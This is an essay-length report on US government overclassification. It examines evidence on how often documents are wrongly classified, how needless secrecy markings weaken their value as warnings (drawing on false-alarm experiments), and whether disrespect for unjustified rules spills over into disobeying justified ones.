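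The deputy secretary of defense's statement is significant because he has little to gain from making his own department look incompetent. The Air Force's notice is weaker evidence, since the Air Force was asking companies for a replacement and had a reason to describe the existing process as bad. Neither the quoted parts of the memorandum nor the notice, as Lawrence describes it, gives an error rate, and "incorrect" can also mean classified too low. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Lawrence that the officials were right to worry about overclassification, but he also discussed the danger of underprotecting information. Whatever the error rate, officials also wanted new software to make a growing volume of classified material easier to manage, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information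 handling* (2026).

### A million diplomatic cables

Inspectors read hundreds or thousands of documents, but Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) analyzed nearly a million in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*. These were State Department cables from the 1970s that the government had since released, each with its original marking. The researchers trained a set of seven algorithms to predict the marking from what an official would have known before sending the cable, including the sender and recipient, the subject, the office responsible and the words of the message. In tests on cables not used in training, the algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables, with fewer than 11 percent false positives (cables wrongly predicted to be classified).

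Classification at the State Department was far from random. Cables about military matters and international negotiations were more likely to be secret, while those about "music" or "meats" almost never were. The algorithms had trouble distinguishing only one label, "Limited Official Use," which, unlike the classification levels, had no definition based on damage.

The algorithms were trained on officials' own markings, so their accuracy measures how consistently officials classified, not whether they classified correctly. If every embassy had needlessly stamped its travel plans Confidential, predicting that marking would still have counted as a success.

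The cables where the prediction and the marking disagreed are more informative, but they don't yield a rate of overclassification either. Souza and colleagues found many cables that seemed overclassified and many that seemed underclassified. Some errors were clerical. The database listed hundreds of cables as unclassified although their text showed they had been confidential. Others looked like misjudgments. One unclassified cable about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son was based on what a confidential informant had told American diplomats. Experts with security clearances thought it would have been highly sensitive at the time.

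The collection has its own biases. It contains no Top Secret cables. Archivists had kept cables on historically important subjects and discarded most of the routine ones, which raised the share that was classified. Another 410,539 cables were still withheld, but this may matter less than it seems, because about 5 percent of them had been marked Secret, almost exactly the same share as among the released cables. The 128,026 cables whose text is missing from the database are more troubling, because Secret messages were more than three times as likely to be missing as unclassified and Limited Official Use ones.

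### What counts as damage

Overcaution alone cannot explain why officials classify both too much and too little. Part of the problem is that the rule gives them little guidance. Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, points out that the executive order defines "damage" merely as harm, and "national security" as national defense or foreign relations. President Nixon's 1972 order had included examples of what could justify Top Secret, such as armed hostilities against the United States or its allies, but later presidents dropped the examples. Aftergood had campaigned against secrecy for years and had sued the CIA over it, but the intelligence agencies agreed with him on this point. A 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded that there appeared to be "no common understanding of classification levels."

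Two people can therefore read the same sentence, apply the same test and disagree. Aftergood found an inconsistency within a single document. A 2004 Senate report left blank the highest price that Iraqi agents would pay for a certain aluminum tube, then printed it, $17.50, nine pages later. Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that the State Department often approves a document for release and the CIA then insists that it stay secret.

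Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment in which the government had given the same documents to several officials to measure how often they disagreed about classification. They suggested that the closest thing was the review of Hillary Clinton's email, in which officials judged that 6.9 percent of the messages she and her aides had treated as unclassified contained classified information. But nobody ran the same check on the rest of the State Department, and the reviewers were not obviously better judges than the people who wrote the messages.

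Without such an experiment, any single percentage depends on who does the reviewing. The best-supported finding is that a few percent of documents fail the order's own test when inspectors apply it generously to whole documents. That figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because the method misses harmless passages in properly classified documents, classification decisions that faithfully follow bad guides, and secrets that comply with the order but are not worth keeping. Estimates of how much higher the true figure is rest on informed opinion, and the 90 percent figures reflect how much some well-placed people would have liked to release.

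### Why officials classify too much

The simplest explanation is that the penalties fall on classifying too little rather than too much. In a passage Aftergood cites, the 9/11 Commission wrote that agencies faced criminal, civil and administrative risks for sharing information "but few rewards." Suppose an analyst thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a paragraph is sensitive. If she wrongly leaves it unmarked, she could lose her clearance and her career. If she wrongly marks it Secret, other people pay to store it securely and do without the information, and she will probably never hear about it. It would make sense for her to mark it even if the chance were one in a million.

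ISOO could do little to change that. By 1997 it had sent agencies only one formal report about abuse of classification, and Garfinkel described its work to the Moynihan Commission as "overseeing agency oversight." The formal rules have improved somewhat since. The DoD Inspector General noted in 2013 that agencies had to rate people who regularly create classified information partly on how they handle it, and to encourage staff to challenge markings they thought wrong. But an employee who challenges a marking takes on extra work and may annoy a colleague. In 2026 Harper still thought Congress should offer cash awards for successful challenges.

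Fear of punishment can't explain all overclassification. The Moynihan Commission described a change to the National Security Council's email system that required staff to certify whether an internal message needed classification before they could send or print it. A former official said this contributed to a decrease in classification there. The penalties had not changed, so some of the earlier markings had presumably been habit. One official's recollection is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the case of the FBI official with the watch list, who had not been afraid of anything in particular.

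One careless entry in a classification guide can lead people who follow it correctly to make thousands of needless markings. The Commission found that many people who classified derivatively did not realize they were doing it, and that most had little or no formal training. For more than a decade before 1995, the executive order said that information in a covered category "shall be classified" if its disclosure could do damage, which encouraged people to stop thinking once they had found the category. President Clinton's order changed "shall" to "may" and required original classifiers to give written reasons, but they could meet this requirement by citing the category again.

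Status used to be another reason for overclassification. Earlier reviewers noted that many officials held original classification authority as a mark of rank. Agencies have since taken it away from almost all of them, yet the reported number of derivative decisions rose from millions in the 1990s to tens of millions in the 2010s. The counts are poor, and email must account for some of the increase, but status among original classifiers cannot have been the main cause. The rank of the officials involved in a cable may also matter. In 1974 the State Department created special designations for cables that involved its most senior officials, and Souza and colleagues found that these cables continued to be highly classified under President Carter. The overall level of secrecy also hardly changed in Carter's first two years, although he had promised an open foreign policy. His preferences evidently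 had little effect on what embassies did every day.

Some officials classify information to make others handle it carefully. The Moynihan Commission found officials who did not trust other agencies with unclassified papers, and it found a similar problem in international agreements. The United States had promised to protect information it received from foreign governments at least as well as they did. Because it had no clear level of protection for sensitive unclassified information, it had to treat much unclassified foreign material as though it were classified. Officials did this because the system gave them no milder option, not because they were lazy or secretive.

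Intelligence agencies have a more respectable reason for classifying material that looks harmless, because an analysis can reveal how the analysts work. They have applied this reasoning even to newspapers and broadcasts, which can supply up to 95 percent of the information they collect in fields such as economics. An adversary might learn something from seeing which articles the CIA found important, but the same reasoning would justify classifying almost anything an analyst reads.

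The remaining motive is concealment, which critics of secrecy mention most. The Pentagon's inspectors saw no sign of it in 2013, but a document seldom shows why someone classified it. The history of the intelligence budget is more suggestive. The CIA published the total for 1997 and 1998 but refused to publish it for 1999. Its director, George Tenet, swore that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and a court accepted this. The government began publishing the figure again in 2007, after the 9/11 Commission had argued that publication would help the executive branch control its own agencies. Aftergood concludes that the secrecy ended when it no longer served the bureaucracy's interests. Tenet may have believed what he swore, but it is hard to see why publishing the total would have been dangerous in 1999 if it was safe in 1998 and 2007.

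In December 1975 an American diplomat sent a cable that apparently confirmed that Indonesia was using American weapons in East Timor in violation of US law. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worried in private about how many people had seen it and said, "Everything on paper will be used against me." That cable is now missing from the State Department's database, along with others from periods when he was making some of his most controversial decisions. Souza and colleagues caution that the gaps do not prove a motive, and that he was dealing with many other matters in the same weeks. If someone did remove the cables on purpose, that person did not think classification was enough protection.

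Instructions can lead staff to add needless restrictions even when nobody has a motive to. The Pentagon lets staff limit who may receive a CUI document, and in the DoD Inspector General's 2026 review, all 12 types of document that had the required block also carried such a limit. Eight were restricted to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors, which rules out sending them to Congress. Limits are optional, but one training aid suggested otherwise. The mandatory course listed "None" as an option without explaining when to choose it, another aid left it out, and the department's website listed a missing limit as a marking error. An employee who correctly left the line blank could therefore be counted in the statistics as having made a mistake. Pentagon officials accepted the criticism and agreed to rewrite their instructions so that staff add limits only as an exception.

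## What a secrecy marking tells the people who see it

When an employee adds a needless limit to a document because a website seems to require one, her readers see the marking but not the reason for it. They may take it as a sign of danger, or they may have seen so many like it that they assume it is routine. As needless markings multiply, readers learn less from every marking, which is the second step in the argument that too much secrecy weakens secrecy.

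The signal value of a secrecy marking is how much a reader can learn from it about whether disclosure would do harm. As with any warning, this depends on how often the marking is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical office has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are sensitive. A strict marker stamps 95 of the sensitive documents and 45 harmless ones, while a broad marker stamps all 100 sensitive documents and 700 harmless ones.

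| | Strict marker | Broad marker |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped documents | 140 | 800 |
| Share of stamped documents that are sensitive | 68 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Sensitive documents among the unstamped | 5 of 860 | 0 of 200 |

Before looking for a stamp, a reader should put the chance that a document is sensitive at 10 percent. The strict marker's stamp raises that chance to 68 percent. The broad marker's stamp raises it only to 12.5 percent, so the reader learns almost nothing from it.

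A reader can learn more from a missing stamp than from a stamp. If officials stamp every sensitive document along with many harmless ones, anything without a stamp is safe to discuss. The defense staff who talked freely about unstamped papers in 1956 evidently trusted the absence of a stamp, and that trust could have been sensible even if most stamps were needless.

Readers in an office with few secrets may learn little from a stamp even when the marker is careful. Suppose the strict marker moves to an office where only 10 of the 1,000 documents are sensitive, and she still stamps 95 percent of the sensitive documents and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 16 percent of the documents she stamps will be sensitive, because there are so many more harmless ones to stamp by mistake.

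An official who classifies whenever she is in doubt makes the same choice that designers of alarms usually make. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set the threshold for an alarm very low so as to miss as few dangers as possible, and most alarms then turn out to be false. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*.

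### Experiments with false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore an alarm after too many false ones. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tested it on 138 students who had to respond to alarms while they worked on a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to alarms at close to the rate at which they were true, answering roughly half when half were true. The other 10 percent or so answered all of them or none. An alarm's urgency made only a modest difference. The better-known article, *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), reports the same number of students and the same main result, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

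*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarm reliability. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic. A red light meant that a container of the product might be faulty, and the students could send the container back or let it pass. The researchers divided them into five groups, for whom 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true.

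Two of these groups faced alarms about as reliable as the stamps in the worked example. By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time responded to about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time responded to almost all. If cleared employees treated stamps the same way, they would heed the strict marker's stamps nearly always and the broad marker's about one time in six.

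There are good reasons to doubt that readers would ignore secrecy stamps as the students ignored alarms, since a sensible reader could obey every stamp while knowing that most are needless. The students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so anyone whose alarms were mostly false would score best by ignoring all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 came close to doing so. But a leaked secret can do far more harm than losing a minute to lock a safe. The strict marker's stamp justifies careful handling if the harm that carelessness would probably do with a sensitive document is at least about one and a half times as large as the effort. The broad marker's stamp justifies it if the harm is at least eight times as large, which it probably is for the name of an agent abroad.

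Real readers may be less patient than that, since they make the effort and most of the harm would fall on other people. They also have to make that effort for 800 documents rather than 140. Manzey and colleagues recommended that operators be required to respond to every alarm when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, as airline pilots usually are with collision warnings. Classification rules already impose this kind of requirement. A cleared employee may not leave a Secret document on her desk because she thinks the stamp is probably wrong.

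False alarms may do more damage than other errors. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two driving experiments. In the first, an early warning sound that was only 80 percent reliable still helped people spot a hazard about 0.4 seconds faster. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the sound did not help at any level of reliability. The researchers cautioned that the experiments also differed in how common hazards were.

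Evidence from outside the laboratory is more disputed. In *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, a case study of Denver, Barnes noted that few studies had documented the effects of false alarms and that academics disagreed about them. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues concluded from published evidence that efforts to reduce the number of alarms in industrial control rooms had been less successful than expected, apparently because operators lost information they needed. The strict marker's readers similarly get no warning about the five sensitive documents she failed to stamp.

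### How a document differs from an alarm

Someone who picks up a document marked Secret can read it and form her own opinion of whether it should be secret, while someone who hears a fire alarm in another building cannot tell whether there is a fire. This difference matters because the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let people check the alarms for themselves.

In their second experiment, 80 students could look up data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The students whose alarms were true only 10 percent of the time checked nearly all of them, and nobody in that group ignored almost every alarm. They made the right decision on 98 percent of the alarms, compared with 82 percent in the group whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time, where people more often obeyed without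 checking. Distrust had made them more accurate, but checking left less time for the other task. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders in that task, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

A third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, which made little difference. In the fourth, the researchers gave students an additional task, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. Students with the least reliable alarms now ignored most of them, but when 30 percent of the alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

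These results suggest that cleared employees with enough time would read a document and judge it for themselves, whatever they thought of secrecy stamps in general. Overworked employees would be more likely to dismiss the stamp without reading the document.

Unlike the students' checks, which were always right, a reader's judgment of a document can be wrong. The meeting agenda that an intelligence agency classified because one word revealed a secret relationship would have looked harmless to almost anyone. A reader who doesn't know about the relationship will count that marking as a false alarm. If this happens often, employees will think markings are less reliable than they are, and even someone who marks only what needs to be secret could get a reputation for overclassification. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a dull document with a marking contains something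 dangerous that they missed.

Cleared employees seldom find out how they have misjudged a marking. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, each student practiced on 100 containers, heard a buzzer after every wrong decision, and was then told exactly how many of the alarms were true. Employees usually get no such feedback, because a document kept secret gives no evidence of what publishing it would have done. Two people in the same office could therefore read the same files for years and disagree widely about how many of the markings were needless.

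Advice on disaster warnings suggests a partial remedy. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing for people who issue them, recommends telling the public why a false alarm occurred, and says that a trusted messenger makes people less complacent. The Moynihan Commission likewise wanted officials to understand why information is secret. A reader who knew that the agenda contained a sensitive word would not have counted its stamp as a mistake. Such explanations are sometimes impossible, because the reason for a secret can be as sensitive as the secret.

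### The prestige of secrets

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports experiments in which people thought information was better when they believed it was secret. These results appear to contradict the claim that people stop taking markings seriously.

In one of three experiments, participants read favorable and unfavorable facts about candidates and rated from 1 to 5 whether to recommend them. The researchers told some participants that the unfavorable facts had been classified and the favorable ones public, and told others the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the unfavorable facts were supposedly secret and 3.01 when the favorable ones were, according to a magazine article reposted on Democratic Underground, an internet forum. Participants gave more weight to the facts they thought were secret.

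In another of the experiments, according to the same article, 56 undergraduates at the University of Colorado evaluated two real policy papers from 1995 on whether the United States should prevent Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper favored intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified. Schneier, in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes their finding that most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. Participants also thought better of other people's decisions based on secret information, according to The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013).

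Undergraduates may react differently from people who handle secrets every day. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog about intelligence analysis, describes the effect as likely to extend to intelligence professionals, and notes that secret information is sometimes actually better. But if people infer quality from secrecy because secret information has often been good, the inference should weaken as they read more trivial secrets. Unlike a student who has never seen a Secret memorandum, an analyst who has seen hundreds about parking and travel has had a chance to learn this.

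In their experiments, Travers and colleagues asked whether information was accurate, well reasoned and useful, which is different from a marking's signal value. A reader deciding how to handle a document needs to know whether disclosing it would do harm. The document's quality doesn't settle that, because an accurate report can be harmless and a badly reasoned one can expose a source. Readers could therefore take markings less seriously as warnings and still be impressed by them. The Dish quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner on how readers approached the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published on the open internet in 2010: "If it was secret, then it must be true."

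Officials have used that prestige in public arguments. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter in a handbook on the American system, describes how they can claim inside knowledge and say that anyone who had it would agree with them. When critics questioned a 1984 presidential directive on unclassified computer data, the man said to be its main author replied, "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily." Even a hint of secrecy may help persuade people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments with nationally representative samples that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

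Secrecy can also make information worse, because fewer people can correct it. According to the handbook chapter, the British navy chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913, largely because it made the decision in secret, and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

It is unclear whether the prestige of a secrecy marking helps protect secrets. A reader who values a document because it is secret has a reason to guard it, but also a reason to mention it to someone she wants to impress.

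### What insiders say about markings

People who work with classified information have described both effects. The clearest testimony that markings become less informative comes from CIA staff who said in the agency's 1976 study that they no longer relied on a plain "Secret" stamp. They were describing their own habits, which makes them better witnesses than a commission describing other people's. But they all worked for one agency, which handled an unusual number of secrets.

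In 1997 the Moynihan Commission found a "continued perception among many inside the Government" that the system classified too much and still failed to protect the most important secrets. It is unclear how many people held this view. The view is also about the whole system, so people can hold it without doubting the marking on the document in front of them, much as drivers may think that many speed limits are too low and still assume that the one outside a school is right.

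Other evidence from the Commission suggests that insiders still took markings seriously. Some employees mistook labels such as "For Official Use Only" for a fourth level of classification, and so gave them more weight than they deserved.

The officials who wrongly classified papers so that other agencies would protect them must have expected people in those agencies to respect a classification stamp. They knew some stamps were unjustified, because they had applied them, yet they still counted on the stamps to work. Each needless stamp also made all the others a slightly less reliable sign that a paper needed protection.

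They may have been right on both counts, because a stamp is both an instruction and a warning. An employee who sees "Secret" on a paper learns that she must lock it up, and she can do so without believing that its contents are dangerous. Researchers could separate the two by surveying cleared employees about how likely particular documents are to do harm if disclosed, then comparing their answers with how they store and discuss those documents. If employees who gave low estimates were just as careful as the rest, markings would have become less useful as warnings without any loss of protection.

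## Whether unjustified rules weaken obedience to justified ones

Spillover is the spread of disrespect from unjustified rules to justified ones issued by the same authority. The argument that too much secrecy weakens secrecy assumes that an employee who thinks most secrecy markings are pointless will grow careless even with papers whose markings she would accept if she thought about them. She might instead still lock up every marked paper. The Coolidge Committee took spillover for granted when it compared defense staff to drinkers under Prohibition, and the later reviews did not test it either.

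Legal scholars also assumed, without testing it, that people who see one law as unjust become less willing to obey unrelated laws. *Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) calls this the "Flouting Thesis" and lists judges and philosophers who had assumed it, along with a British commission that declared in 2000 that there could be "no doubt" that the policing of cannabis weakened respect for the law. After what she describes as an exhaustive search, Nadler found nobody who had tested it. Lawrence Friedman, a legal scholar, had asked in 1975 how far the disrespect blamed on Prohibition had really spread, and researchers knew little more thirty years later.

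### Three kinds of disobedience

An employee who tells her husband the date of the agency's family day, although the memorandum announcing it is marked Confidential, has disobeyed a bad rule. If she then grows careless with other Confidential papers, including some she would admit are sensitive, her disobedience has spread to similar rules. If she also stops reporting her foreign contacts and lends a colleague her password, it has spread to the agency's rules in general. The argument about overclassification depends on disobedience spreading at least to other marked papers.

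There is plenty of evidence that people disobey rules they disagree with. Nadler cites surveys in which people who strongly disapproved of an offense such as theft were the least likely to report having committed it. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) cites another survey, in which people who disagreed with speeding and marijuana laws were much more likely to break those laws. This evidence does not show that disobeying rules they reject leads people to disobey rules they accept. If anything, it suggests that people judge each rule separately, in which case justified secrets would be safe despite overclassification.

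In a 1988 telephone survey, people who had heard of a friend, neighbor or coworker paying more tax than they supposedly owed thought tax law in general was less fair and were more willing to cheat on their own taxes. This is roughly comparable to one unjustified Secret marking weakening respect for other Secret markings. But as Nadler points out, the survey cannot show which came first. People who already meant to cheat may have found it convenient to believe that the tax authorities had treated their friends badly.

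### Nadler's experiments

Nadler had 98 undergraduates read six newspaper-style stories. Three described laws or proposed laws on the seizure of property connected with crime, income tax on the middle class, and a power for landlords to search apartments without a warrant. Half the students read versions that stressed the benefits of each law, and half read versions that made it look unjust. A different experimenter then asked them, in what appeared to be a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offenses, from illegal parking to drunk driving.

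Students who had read about the unjust laws said they were more likely to break other laws. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. In a random pair with one student from each group, the student who had read about unjust laws would report the greater willingness to break laws about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the stories had no effect. The gap was clearest for copying software. It was less certain for illegal parking, taking office supplies and eating groceries without paying. For speeding, underage drinking and drunk driving, it could have been due to chance. Tax evasion showed no visible gap, although one of the three unjust laws was a tax law. Nadler's explanation is that the students, whose average age was under 19, had probably filed few tax returns.

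These were also only statements of intention. A student who has just read about a stupid law may say that she would copy software and then not do it. Researchers cannot easily test actual behavior, because it would be unethical to encourage people to commit real offenses.

Nadler's solution was a mock trial. She showed 228 students a television report about David Cash, a young man who walked away while his friend was attacking a child. The friend then murdered the child. Afterwards, some students read that Cash had gone to prison for a year, and others read that he had not been punished. The students then served as jurors in what they thought was a separate study. The defendant was a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping cart, and because of his earlier convictions, a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The judge told the jurors that they must follow the law regardless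 of sympathy, so a not-guilty vote counted as disobedience. Nadler later ran nearly the same experiment online with 149 adults.

| Share voting not guilty | Cash unpunished | No story about Cash | Cash punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 percent | 40 percent | 41 percent |
| Adults | 39 percent | 24 percent | 16 percent |

The students' verdicts did not depend on what had happened to Cash. The women leaned in the direction Nadler had predicted and the men leaned the other way, but she had not expected this difference and found it only after the main test had failed, so it deserves little weight. The adults' verdicts did depend on what had happened to Cash, but neither group that read about him differed reliably from adults who had read nothing about him, so the injustice may have encouraged disobedience or the just outcome may have discouraged it. In a separate rating, adults who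 read that Cash had gone unpunished judged the homeless man less guilty than both other groups did, which gives more support to the first explanation.

The choice of trial makes the results harder to apply to secrecy. Many people would find a life sentence for stealing a shopping cart excessive, as Nadler expected when she chose the case. Her jurors were therefore defying a second doubtful rule, whereas the argument about overclassification is that unjustified rules lead people to defy justified ones. Some jurors may simply have compared the two men. If someone who abandoned a child can go free, life in prison for stealing a shopping cart seems even more unfair, and a juror can think so without losing respect for the law in general.

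### Pens and coins

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured what people did instead of what they said they would do. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion, and used pens that the researchers had numbered in invisible ink. Among students with a strong moral conviction that abortion should be legal, 25 percent kept the pen after reading about a guilty verdict, and none did after reading about an acquittal. The pattern was reversed among students without that conviction, of whom 4 percent kept the pen after a guilty verdict and 15 percent after an acquittal.

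The result is less robust than the percentages suggest. The published test results imply that the 25 percent was three students out of 12, compared with none out of 28. If one of the three had returned the pen, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold under an exact test, which suits such small groups.

In Mullen and Nadler's second experiment, adults wrote about someone else's immoral act, a task that had frustrated them, or a typical Tuesday. Each participant then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to two dollars more. Tails was reported by 76 percent of the group that had written about an immoral act, 63 percent of the frustrated group, and about 60 percent of the Tuesday group. Only the 76 percent differed reliably from the 50 percent expected if everyone reported honestly. But Mullen and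 Nadler did not compare the groups with one another. With 106 people divided among three groups, a gap of 15 points between two of them could easily be chance.

Neither experiment quite tests spillover. The pens belonged to the researchers, who had nothing to do with the verdict, and people in the coin experiment could write about wrongdoing by anyone, including people with no authority. Lost respect for the jury cannot fully explain why a student offended by its verdict would keep a researcher's pen. Mullen and Nadler suggest, among other possibilities, that people who have just thought about wrongdoing may see it as common and therefore more acceptable. A needless marking on a parking memorandum is unlikely to have that effect, because the person who applied it has not obviously done anything immoral.

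Unjust outcomes also seemed to matter only to students who cared about the issue as a moral question. The other students thought the conviction somewhat less fair than the acquittal, but they took fewer pens after the conviction. An employee may find the Confidential stamp on the family-day memorandum silly without being morally offended by it. A stamp that concealed a crime would probably offend her. If this spillover occurs inside agencies, classification that hides wrongdoing should cause much more of it than ordinary overclassification, which hides nothing anyone would care about.

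### Outrageous sentences and ordinary ones

The strongest experimental support comes from two experiments published in 2010 by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and his colleagues Geoffrey Goodwin and Michael Reisig. In the first, 59 people answered questions about their attitudes toward criminal law and then read about seven real cases. According to Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, one defendant had received eight years for importing seafood in plastic instead of cardboard containers, and a serial rapist had avoided jail because his father was a diplomat. Participants then answered the same questions again, imagining that they lived under the legal system responsible for those cases. In their second answers, they were less willing to comply and cooperate with the law.

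People who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers hope to see, so the second experiment compared separate groups. People who had read about fair sentences averaged 6.22 on a nine-point scale of support for the law, while those who had read the seven cases averaged around 5. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, critics of Robinson's theory, called these experiments the most robust support for it so far, but added that the difference was not particularly large given that participants had read seven extreme cases in a row.

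The scale measures more than obedience. Three of its eight questions ask whether a prohibition or a long prison sentence would convince the respondent that an act was wrong. The equivalent question for secrecy markings would be whether people believe what the markings imply, and a person can stop believing that while still obeying them. The other five questions are closer to obedience. They ask, for example, whether people would report a neighbor who keeps too many dogs, or go back to pay a restaurant bill they had forgotten.

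Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tried to measure the effect of more ordinary disagreements. They asked 530 people what the maximum sentences for 17 crimes were and what they should be, and treated the gap as a measure of dissatisfaction with the law. The participants then answered Nadler's questions about how likely they were to commit various offenses. People who were more dissatisfied said they were slightly more likely to break the law. The correlation was 0.1 in one half of the sample, which could be due to chance, and 0.22 in the other half, where dissatisfaction accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how likely people said they were to offend.

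The researchers had added burglary and unjustified homicide to Nadler's list, and almost everyone in both halves of the sample said they would not commit either. This is unsurprising, since people have many reasons not to kill besides respect for legislators. But it suggests that any spillover is mostly limited to minor offenses, where people have few other reasons to obey.

In a further experiment, researchers divided 236 people into three groups and had two of them read about unfair sentences, such as ten years in prison for stealing a T-shirt. They found no significant difference between the groups on either Nadler's questions or Robinson's scale. The cases were different from those in the earlier experiments and less dramatic, so this was not an exact repetition. It is still a useful independent check, and it is evidence against the idea that any noticeable injustice weakens obedience.

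The critics left open that injustice has some effect. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein concluded that ignoring people's views about deserved punishment probably causes no more noncompliance than ignoring their views about practical goals, such as preventing crime. Robinson and Holcomb later defended the theory. They conceded that a criminal law based on the community's sense of justice has weaknesses, though not the ones the critics claimed, and argued that every alternative has worse ones. That may be a good reason to base criminal law on the community's sense of justice, but it is not evidence of a larger effect on obedience.

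The results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on how bad the injustice is. Seven appalling cases changed people's answers by about one point out of nine, while the milder cases made no measurable difference. Most needless secrecy markings are far milder still. For example, marking a travel schedule Confidential sends no one to prison unless someone discloses it and the government prosecutes.

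### Learning from other people's violations

People may also break rules because they see others do it. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) reports that workers who learned about celebrities evading taxes stole more at work. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the effect was stronger when people thought the two norms were similar. It could also extend to rather different norms if observers had first had a chance to commit the violation they had seen.

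There is reason to expect more spillover between secrets than between, say, tax evasion and theft, because a needless Secret stamp looks identical to a justified one and imposes the same duties. An employee who has already talked about a needlessly classified family day has also broken the rule herself, and might find the next violation easier.

But the workers in this experiment were responding to bad behavior, and nobody had told them that the tax laws were unjust. In an agency, the equivalent would be a senior official who gives classified information to a reporter and keeps his job. Leakers may learn from such officials, as the CIA's 1976 study suggested. An agency could have this problem without having needless markings, or the reverse.

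### Legitimacy and fair procedures

The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known survey research on why people obey laws they could easily break. According to Nadler's summary, compliance in matters such as littering, noise and parking was correlated with believing that the particular act was wrong, and with believing that the law in general deserves respect and obedience. The second belief amounts to seeing the law as legitimate.

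Surveys like these do not establish whether legitimacy causes obedience. Nadler notes that a person's general sense of obligation can come from personality, political values or past encounters with the police. Caution, for example, might lead someone both to respect the law and to park legally. Behavior could also shape belief, since someone who parks illegally every day has a reason to decide that the law deserves little respect. Experiments can establish which comes first, but most experiments on unjust laws measured intentions, and the few that measured behavior were small.

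Even if Tyler was right about the cause, parts of his work count against spillover. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people generally feel a strong obligation to obey laws even when they disagree with them. In a 2006 afterword, which Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein quote, he wrote that legitimacy depends on whether the police and courts follow just procedures, not on whether the authorities' decisions are favorable or fair. On this view, employees could consider many markings mistaken and still feel bound by all of them.

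Robinson gives more weight to outcomes. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, Bowers and Robinson (2012) distinguish between the legitimacy a system gains from fair procedures and the "moral credibility" it gains from just results. The experiments have not settled which matters more. Mullen and Nadler told some students that the abortion trial was fair, and told others that the judge had silenced the defendant and that opponents of abortion had dominated the jury. There was no significant difference in how many pens the two groups took. Tyler and Jaime Napier disputed the broader claim that moral convictions override people's concern for fair procedures.

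To keep its employees' respect, an agency that classifies too much has to stop marking harmless papers if they mainly care about outcomes. If they mainly care about procedures, explaining its decisions and taking challenges seriously might be enough, even if it went on marking too much. Agencies have often done neither. The office that classified its briefing slides out of habit combined a doubtful marking with a poor procedure, so if its employees had lost respect for the rules, it would be hard to tell which was the cause.

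### Punishment and effort

Economic theories explain obedience only by the expected penalty for breaking a rule, leaving out legitimacy. Nadler criticizes them for this, and describes an argument by Robinson and John Darley that most people obey mainly because they want to do right or fear the disapproval of people around them. But her examples, like Tyler's, mostly concern offenses with small penalties. Someone who discloses a secret can lose a career or go to prison, so fear of punishment may matter more for secrecy rules.

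Punishment can deter violations only where someone might notice them. The Stilwell panel reported in 1985 that investigators looked into few security violations and that even fewer led to punishment. Some of the most likely violations, such as a hint over dinner or a remark to a former colleague, are also the hardest to detect. Mullen and Nadler cite a 1975 experiment in which people who had been underpaid for one task took more than their share in another, especially when they did not expect to meet their new partner. Participants in the pen and coin experiments also had good reason to think that nobody could catch them. Legitimacy probably matters most in private conversations, which inspectors cannot monitor.

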